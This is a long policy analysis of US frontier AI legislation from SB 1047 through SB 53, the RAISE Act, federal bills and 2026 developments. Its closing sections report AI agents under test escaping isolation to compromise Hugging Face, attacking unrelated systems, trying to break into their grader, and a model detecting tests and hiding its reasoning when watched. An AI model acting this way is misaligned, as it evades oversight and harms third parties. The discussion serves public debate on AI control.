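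The bill's restrictions on releasing models were much stronger. It would have barred a developer from making a covered model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would have made that judgement first, but the attorney general could have challenged it in court.

The same ban applied to internal use, except for training or evaluating the model itself or complying with the law. Before using an unreleased model to write code for its successor, a company would have had to assess whether this was safe. The European AI Act is less clear about such use.

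### What changed between February and August

Early versions of the bill came closer to restricting research. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes the March text, which required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities and to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule them out had to add safeguards and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly committee's June summary no longer includes this restriction on training.

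The March version also had no cost test. It covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. As training methods improved, the second group could have come to include quite cheap models. By June, Wiener had added the $100 million minimum, and the benchmark clause was gone.

The California Chamber of Commerce identified a real flaw in early versions of the bill. A developer could avoid most duties by showing that its model was harmless, but it had to do so before training, when there was no model to test. The Assembly committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model, including the chamber's own members, would have had to assess it and would have had more duties than before.

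The committee's June version went further by requiring developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. That would have been close to a licence, with a private auditor in place of an agency. The final bill kept yearly audits and started them in 2026 instead, but developers could release a model without waiting for the result.

Most of the other concessions came in June and August:

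| What lawmakers removed | When | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt over whether developers must shut down copies they don't control | June | Open-source developers and the chamber: nobody can switch off a downloaded model |
| Duty to specify exact tests before training | August | Developers learn what to test as they go |
| Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | August | Critics feared too much bureaucracy |
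| Civil penalties where there was no harm or imminent threat | August | Companies, including Anthropic, feared premature enforcement |
| Uniform public prices for access to models and computing | August | Start-ups and larger companies feared unintended consequences |

The August amendments also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury, which had alarmed engineers, though existing law on false statements to public agencies still applied. They replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. A developer that took reasonable precautions could then comply even if its model later caused serious harm.

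Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) attributes the changes to proposals from Anthropic and others. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, claimed that Wiener had merely renamed the Frontier Model Division the Board of Frontier Models. This is wrong, because the June version of the bill already had both, but the newsletter was right that some of the division's work survived. An existing agency would take over setting thresholds, issuing guidance and regulating auditors, and the board would grow from five members to nine.

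### Supporters and opponents

In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a statement from his office after the final vote, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "light touch" and said it codified promises that the largest companies had already made. The comparison was fair, since the companies' promises at the Seoul summit that May restricted training more, on paper, than SB 1047 would have. The bill would have added a way to take the companies to court.

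Wiener also denied that the bill addressed imaginary risks. He told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people were already trying to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that he did not want AI to make this easier.

Hinton thought the bill took a "very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". He, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), and stressed that it had no licensing regime.

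Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but California should probably pass the bill, because he had long wanted governments to regulate AI like any other product that could endanger the public. His own company would have had to comply, as the Grok-3 example shows.

The other large developers mostly disagreed. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and thought the bill created an uncertain legal environment, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Altman had also proposed in 2023 that a federal or global agency, not a state one, handle licensing. Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development.

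Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt universities and small companies, which depend on models that larger developers share. Andreessen's firm, a leading opponent of the bill, had invested in her start-up. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, thought lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

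Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley. In a letter after the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited Wiener for more "flexibility and clarity" but still found "substantial problems".

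Anthropic took a position between the two camps. In July it offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. In August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway to what it had asked for, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It said it was not certain of this, so Newsom could read the letter either as support or as permission not to act.

### How the objections hold up

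The fear for start-ups does not fit the final text very well. The bill gave a company a developer's duties only if it spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model, or $10 million on fine-tuning an existing one, and few would call a company of that size a small start-up. Li's more indirect concern was better. If Meta stopped sharing its models because of the bill, a laboratory with a tiny budget would suffer even though the bill placed no duties on it.

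Meta could have kept releasing models like Llama 3.1 405B, which the bill did not cover, and the shutdown rule applied only to copies under the developer's control. But the developer of a larger open-weight model would have had to consider what people might do after removing its safeguards. If the model could then help someone build a biological weapon, releasing it would probably have been illegal. Preventing such releases was arguably the bill's purpose. However, a cautious company might also have withheld a harmless model because it could not predict what a judge would consider an unreasonable risk.

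The drafting was less careful about modified copies. Read literally, the bill counted a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Stripping the safeguards from a model costs far less. Developers still had to test for the risks of such modifications before release, so the gap might not have mattered much, but it could have led to legal disputes.

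Several opponents said developers would be liable for crimes that other people committed with their models. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted responsibility to rest with the user who intended the harm. Under the final bill, a developer would be liable only if its model had caused or materially enabled a critical harm and the developer had breached a duty, usually by failing to take reasonable care. A developer that had tested its model carefully would not automatically be liable for someone else's misuse of it. Ng's comparison to a motor is a poor one in this respect, because a motor's manufacturer can do little to prevent its use in a bomb, whereas an AI developer can check whether its model gives advice on making bombs and train it to refuse.

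The case for leaving AI safety rules to the federal government looked stronger in 2024 than it does now. A patchwork of 50 state laws would be a nuisance, and state officials know less than federal ones about nuclear or biological weapons. The bill was written to reduce conflict with federal policy. It required developers to consider federal guidance and would not have applied where federal law overrode it. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) still objected that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. But neither the federal reporting duty nor the voluntary tests required developers to take reasonable care, and the reporting duty ended less than four months after the veto.

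### The votes and the veto

Lawmakers gave the bill large majorities, although opposition grew as the text became milder. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a record of the bill's progress, shows these floor votes:

| Date in 2024 | Chamber | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
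| 29 August | Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

Some reports give slightly different totals. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), for example, lists the Assembly vote as 49 to 15.

Newsom had a month to decide whether to sign the bill, while the technology industry lobbied intensely. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, explains that without a federal law, the bill would have become the national standard in practice.

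In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

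Newsom took the danger seriously. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did not act. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, all aimed at specific, known risks.

Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, attacked regulating the uses of AI instead of the models. He argued that if a company builds a dangerous system and the law restricts only what people may do with it, nobody can enforce those restrictions on the users, "let alone on the systems themselves".

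He is right about the kinds of harm in this bill. A model that can help design a weapon still has that ability when a customer asks it for a recipe, so its basic functions are irrelevant. Newsom's worry about small models was more reasonable, and DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 percent of the compute needed to fall under the bill, soon supported it. But if small models are dangerous too, the obvious remedy is to cover more models, and Newsom also worried about restricting innovation. He demanded evidence, but the bill would have produced some through tests, audits and incident reports, while the federal institute he praised depended on companies' goodwill.

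The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill's last Senate vote met that threshold, but its last Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed. The legislature did not attempt an override, and it had not overridden any governor in more than 40 years.

### The state laws that followed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise him on what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li was one of its three leaders. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended more openness from developers about their safety practices, outside evaluation of models, legal protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting by companies. It advised against relying on compute alone to decide whom to regulate, and noted that models had become considerably more capable since the veto. The group did not endorse a particular bill, but its recommendations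 had much in common with SB 1047.

Wiener used the recommendations for a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law also protects whistleblowers. This time Anthropic endorsed the bill without reservations about whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

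SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care and no ban on release. A company that honestly publishes a weak framework and follows it has largely complied. To address fears about the effect on start-ups, the law reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, though it still defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations.

New York's legislature tried to keep more of SB 1047. The RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the release ban and cut the penalties by 90 percent, but New York kept a shorter deadline than California's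 for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026.

| Rule | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Required shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
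| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model like Grok-3, the maximum first penalty under SB 1047 would have been about 64 times the maximum under SB 53. The SB 53 penalty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for a single violation can never exceed 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

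SB 53 also defines incidents more narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. Even without injuries, it must report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody was physically hurt. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report the break-in within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

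## Congress in 2024, and why no frontier AI law passed

Only Congress could have created a national licence for frontier models, and in April 2024 four senators proposed one. By the end of the year Congress also had two long reports on AI policy and a bill to let officials block dangerous models, but it had not passed a law limiting frontier AI.

### A licence for four dangers

The four senators were Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and independent Angus King. On 16 April they published a two-page plan for dealing with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from AI. King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024) describes the plan as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from AI.

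AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces the plan. The plan would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. The senators took this threshold from Biden's executive order but left out the order's much lower threshold for biology models, so a specialised biology model trained with fewer operations could have helped design a virus without needing a licence.

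The plan had rules for three stages:

- Hardware: companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.
- Development: a developer would notify the overseer before training began, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model from leaks and theft.
- Deployment: a developer would need a licence to release the model.

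The licence would have come in tiers. A low-risk model might have qualified for open release, and a riskier one only for release to vetted customers or limited public use. Developers would not have needed permission to train a model, so the plan restricted releases much more than research.

The senators left open who would issue the licences. They suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of several agencies like the one that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies. The Energy Department had supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. Commerce had the technical standards agency and the bureau that enforces export controls, but it also exists to promote American business.

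In the letter that accompanied the plan, the senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried that one tool would gather it for people without expertise. They cited RAND among several groups with evidence that AI could assist a biological attack, although RAND's test that January had found no significant difference. But the senators were writing about future models, and presented the plan as a way to open a discussion. According to Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, they accepted comments until 17 May.

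### The missing danger

MIRI (2024) sent its comments on the last day. It called the plan "an excellent first step" but objected that all four dangers involved people misusing AI. Nothing in the plan dealt with a model that caused harm on its own, even when its user meant well.

The omission affected when the rules would apply as well as what they covered. A terrorist normally needs access to a model, so a check before release makes sense. But a model could copy itself to another computer during training or internal testing, before anyone had applied for a licence. MIRI therefore wanted developers to test for autonomous behaviour from the training stage onwards, and to design their security to prevent a model from escaping as well as being stolen. A licence for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, which happened during a test.

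MIRI acknowledged that such tests would be hard to write. Experts can check for misuse by listing the steps in making a weapon and seeing whether the model helps with them. Checking for loss of control would require finding out everything the model can do, and MIRI conceded that nobody knew how to do this reliably. An agency that required a convincing test result might never have issued a licence. That difficulty is a reason to begin with misuse, as the senators did, but it does not explain why the plan required no tests for loss of control. Developers could at least have reported the results of imperfect tests.

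MIRI also wanted outside audits and warned that safety training is easy to undo. It argued that if a developer planned to publish a model's weights, regulators should judge the model as if it had received no safety training. Under that standard, very few powerful models would have qualified for the open-release tier.

### The Senate roadmap

The four senators had addressed their letter to Schumer, the Democrat Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who had run the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and heard from more than 150 experts there, including Tegmark and Andreessen. Schumer's group published a 31-page roadmap for legislation on 15 May 2024, as Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*.

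In its roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed industry standards, but it did not adopt the licence or the 10^26 threshold. It wanted committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, with "proxy metrics" where tests were not good enough. Training compute would be an obvious proxy. The working group also asked committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release, the question Romney's group had tried to answer a month earlier.

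The working group asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. This approach was sensible but slow. Experts had not agreed on any of these points, and the AI Impacts survey suggests they were unlikely to agree soon.

The working group's strictest idea, in the chapter on national security, was to develop a way to decide when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Energy Department treats nuclear weapons data. A classification law could restrict far more than a release licence, since it might stop researchers from discussing how a model works. The senators suggested only that committees develop a framework, and the idea received much less attention than their request for funding.

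The senators wanted Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI innovation, a figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that had finished its work in 2021. The money would have funded safety testing, but also chip design, robotics, biotechnology and a national computing resource for researchers. The senators also suggested emergency funding until the regular budget reached that level, but Congress did not provide the $32 billion.

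IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, welcomed the roadmap as a guide to more consistent and stable regulation, according to Lawfare. IBM had opposed a licensing agency the year before, and the roadmap did not ask for one. The AI Now Institute and other civil society groups responded with a "shadow report" that complained the senators had offered money to the industry but few enforceable protections to the public. These groups were mostly worried about discrimination, surveillance and jobs, but someone who feared that AI would cause human extinction could have made the same complaint, because nearly every recommendation asked a committee to consider or explore something.

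Schumer said the work would continue in the committees "with urgency and humility", according to The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap*. The next day, the law firm Mintz judged in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024) that a comprehensive AI law remained unlikely before the end of that Congress.

### The framework becomes a bill

On 19 December Romney's group, which now included the New Hampshire Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned its plan into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with staff on loan from agencies such as the Energy Department and the National Security Agency.

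| | Framework, April | Bill, December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Dangers | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Before training | Notify the overseer | No separate notice |
| During training | Safeguards and cybersecurity | Government standards for both |
| Release | Only with a licence | Allowed unless the office prohibits it |
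| Overseer | Four options | New office in Commerce |

The most important change was to the release rule. Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until an agency approves it, whereas the bill would have allowed release if the office did nothing. The developer would first have had to run a government-designed evaluation, submit the results and notify the office. Officials could then have reviewed the model, with 90 days to finish. The bill did not expressly require the developer to wait for that review, though the Commerce Department could have written rules on timing.

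A developer whose application was refused could ask for another review, which officials would have to finish within 90 days, and could also appeal to the commerce secretary, who would have another 90 days to decide. The initial review, second review and appeal could have taken about nine months in total. A competitor could release a better model in that time, so developers would have had a strong reason to fix problems before applying.

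Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and breaking any of the bill's rules could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. After about two months at that rate, a company would owe as much as the maximum that SB 1047 would have set for a first violation involving a model like Grok-3.

Although the bill focused on release, it would also have regulated development. The office would have written compulsory standards for reducing the listed risks while a model was being built, including when developers selected and processed training data. In principle, it could have required developers to remove certain virology papers from that data. The bill did not limit model size or what researchers could publish.

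### Measuring the added danger

The office would have compared each model with a "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to any model covered by the bill. This partly avoids the weakness of NTIA's marginal risk test, which restarts the comparison with each release.

The earlier example of 1,000 would-be virus makers shows how the bill's test differs from NTIA's. Ten succeeded with internet searches, 14 with an existing open-weight model and 15 with a new one. NTIA's test would attribute one extra success to the new model. The bill would attribute five if both models exceeded 10^26 operations, but only one if the older model fell below that threshold, because its help would then be part of the baseline.

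Everything therefore depended on the threshold, which was hard to change. The commerce secretary would have recommended updates at least every two years, but Congress would have had to pass them. MIRI had warned that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months, and had wanted the regulator to be able to adjust the number quickly. Two years contain three such halvings:

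10^26 × (1/2)³ = 1.25 × 10^25

By the first update, a developer could in theory have used an eighth of the compute to match a model at the threshold and avoided the law.

The bill did not address MIRI's main criticism, and it barred the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A cyber test might show that a model could break out of a company's network, but not whether it would try. The bill also defined releasing a model as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer could have used a dangerous model internally without a review.

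The bill's drafting had at least one gap. A covered model had to be "accessible to users in the United States", yet most duties applied before release, when a model might have no users. Read literally, the definition excluded the unreleased models that the office was supposed to review. A court would probably have rejected that reading because it would make much of the bill pointless, but the senators would have been wise to fix the wording.

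The sponsors of the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act had no time to pass it, because that Congress ended 15 days after the bill's introduction. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) records only one action, the Senate's referral of the bill to its Commerce Committee, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the group's director called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. He was right about its ambition, but a bill introduced that late is mainly a draft for the next Congress, and Romney, who led the bill, was about to retire.

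### The House prefers existing regulators

Two days before Romney's bill, a House task force published its recommendations. The leaders of both parties had set it up in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, led it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science. Their report of about 250 pages contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024).

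The task force wanted Congress to proceed in small steps and rely on the regulators that already oversee each industry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle AI in medical devices, and financial regulators would handle AI in lending. These agencies know where a mistake would hurt people and already have legal powers. A program that is harmless in a video game can be deadly in a hospital, so a single set of rules would probably be too strict for games or too lax for hospitals.

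Obernolte opposed creating a new agency to license AI in general. He has argued that it is easier to teach the FDA about AI than to teach a new agency everything the FDA knows about keeping patients safe. Lieu had called for a dedicated AI agency in January 2023, partly because an agency can correct its mistakes without another act of Congress. The task force's gradual approach addressed the same concern by having Congress write less into law at once.

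Obernolte's argument is convincing for medical devices but less so as an argument against licensing, because the FDA is itself a licensing agency whose permission many devices need before they can be sold. His approach would keep licences for particular uses but not require one for the general model underneath. But a model that can help design a virus doesn't belong to any industry until someone uses it, and a model that escapes from a developer's computers may never have a customer. No existing regulator was clearly responsible for either.

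The final report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI has chapters on farming, small business, energy, copyright and health care, among others. Its largest omission is that it has no chapter on frontier models or loss of control, though it does discuss national security and weapons risks. The task force did not propose a compute threshold, mandatory testing before release or a power to stop training. Like NTIA, it found little evidence for restricting open-weight models. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the task force's proposals as focused on the global race for leadership in AI innovation.

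NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* pointed out that few legislative days remained and quick action was unlikely. Obernolte did not know what would become of the task force.

### A call to race

The most prominent proposal in November 2024 was to speed up advanced AI development rather than restrict it. On 19 November, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study how trade with China affects national security, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people in every kind of thinking, before anyone else did.

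The commission's project would largely have paid private companies, unlike the original Manhattan Project, which was a secret military programme. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre firms. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, so that developers would get chips and equipment faster. Biden had used the same law to make developers report on their models.

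The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report gave little evidence that China was racing to build such systems. Even if China was not racing, the commission's proposal could have started a race. In the two-country example, a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, and a public American programme would give Beijing good reason to expect the United States to race. The commission could reply that the United States might lose its lead by waiting for proof. Congress did not create the programme in 2024, so its failure to pass a limit was not a decision to accelerate.

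### Why nothing passed

Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2024 partly because any such law needed support from both parties. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Responsibility for AI was also split among many committees. The Senate working group wrote that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee", and then gave the work back to the committees.

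Romney's four options for an overseer probably made this harder, though that is an inference. Different committees supervise the Commerce and Energy Departments, so choosing an agency would also have meant choosing which senators gained power over AI. The sponsors did not choose Commerce until their December bill.

Opposition to licensing cannot be the whole explanation, because much milder bills failed too. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. In September the House Science Committee approved a bill for a similar centre. Both bills relied on voluntary cooperation from developers, and neither became law.

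Lobbying grew quickly. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, counted the organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI, and the companies disclosed what they spent on federal lobbying:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations lobbying on AI | 458 | 648 |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 |
| Cohere | $70,000 | $230,000 |

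The number of organisations rose by about 41 percent, and the three developers together spent more than four times as much. These figures don't show that the industry stopped Congress from acting, as many commentators infer, though it may well have helped. Companies have to disclose the subject of their lobbying but not which side they took, and many of the 648 organisations may have wanted research money or copyright protection. The evidence of industry influence is stronger in California, where companies publicly fought a specific bill that was close to becoming law, whereas no frontier bill in Congress got near a vote.

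The argument about China clearly influenced what senators wrote. Romney's group promised to protect the American lead in its April letter and put "American dominance" in the title of its December bill. The argument did not stop these five senators from supporting a federal power to block models. It is impossible to tell whether it would have led others to vote against the idea, because no vote was held.

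The election made the parties' positions clearer. Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's AI order. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, calling it a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform did not mention catastrophic risks. That month Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, partly because they disliked Biden's approach to AI and other technology. The Washington Post reported that Trump's allies were drafting an order to start "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and review what they considered burdensome rules.

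Not every prominent Trump supporter opposed limits. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans, months after saying that California should probably pass SB 1047. AI was a minor subject in a campaign about inflation and immigration, so the result is weak evidence of what voters wanted Congress to do about frontier models.

The election came too late to explain most of the inaction. Mintz had predicted the inaction in May, before the Republicans adopted their platform, and Romney introduced his bill six weeks after the election. If Kamala Harris had won, the executive order would probably have stayed in force, but the bill would still have lapsed in January and its sponsors would have had to start again.

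RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 American experts in January and February 2025 to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts were not very optimistic that most of the measures were feasible or even desirable, and they became more sceptical over the rounds. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action on catastrophic risks was unlikely in the near term. The study is evidence of what specialists expected just after Trump took office, but not of why the previous Congress passed no frontier AI law.

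After the election, Republicans were set to control the House, the Senate and the White House, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted when the task force published its report. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had strongly criticised Biden's AI policies, was about to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which had just received Romney's bill.

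## How the US debate changed in 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending the requirement to report large training runs. In June, his commerce secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

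Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Congress had no federal rules to replace the state laws, and many Republicans did not want the federal government to overrule their governors.

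Three weeks later the administration published its AI Action Plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text, which calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and give less to states whose rules might make it less effective. The plan also encouraged open-weight models and left each developer to decide whether to release one.

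The administration conceded in the plan that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The Future of Life Institute had used the same fact to argue for a pause, but the administration concluded that the government should fund more research into how models work.

In December 2025, after Congress had again failed to override state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order against them. It directed federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to limit their access to some federal funds, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). It exempted laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own purchases of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's and New York's frontier laws would remain law unless a judge struck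 them down or Congress overrode them.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the order as a way to spare start-ups from many different state rules. That is a reasonable worry about AI laws in general, but a poor argument against California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to large companies.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

While the government was removing rules, some people who had wanted a pause began asking for stronger restrictions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed it, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

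*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. The statement set no end date, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause. The first condition could take decades to meet, since AI researchers have never come close to agreeing about the danger. The ban would let companies keep training models that fall short of superintelligence, but the statement did not explain how anyone would recognise when they should stop.

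In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced a bill to ban the construction of new AI data centres and cited both documents in support of it. The bill's text on the government's GovInfo site includes Amodei's remark that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. A construction ban is easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because inspectors can see a building. But it would restrict computing for every purpose, including running the models people already use, and a company that already had enough chips could carry on training.

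### What reopened the question in 2026

The models had become much better at building AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that by late 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. Google's Logan Kilpatrick reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems doing the work of building more capable ones, which had been mostly a forecast in 2024.

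In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, and it later acknowledged that they had accessed four other services. Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had reached outside organisations' real systems during evaluations, and Meta reported one similar case. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office cited all of these incidents as grounds for acting.

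METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, METR found that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them.

These incidents don't show that AI systems want power, and human carelessness contributed a lot to some of them. Meta's model got onto the internet because somebody had set up the test incorrectly. But the companies lost control of their systems during the testing they had asked the public to trust.

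The companies' promises to stop also looked weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, as Miotti had warned it might. Under the new policy, it would not pause alone if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In August, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls the pause admirable but reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe.

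Rodriguez attributes this to competition, because each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework even allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The administration's position

Under the December order, Kratsios and the White House AI adviser David Sacks were to draft a national standard that would override state laws. The resulting legislative framework, published in March 2026, called on Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to the Associated Press. These measures would not stop a company from training a model of any size without telling anyone.

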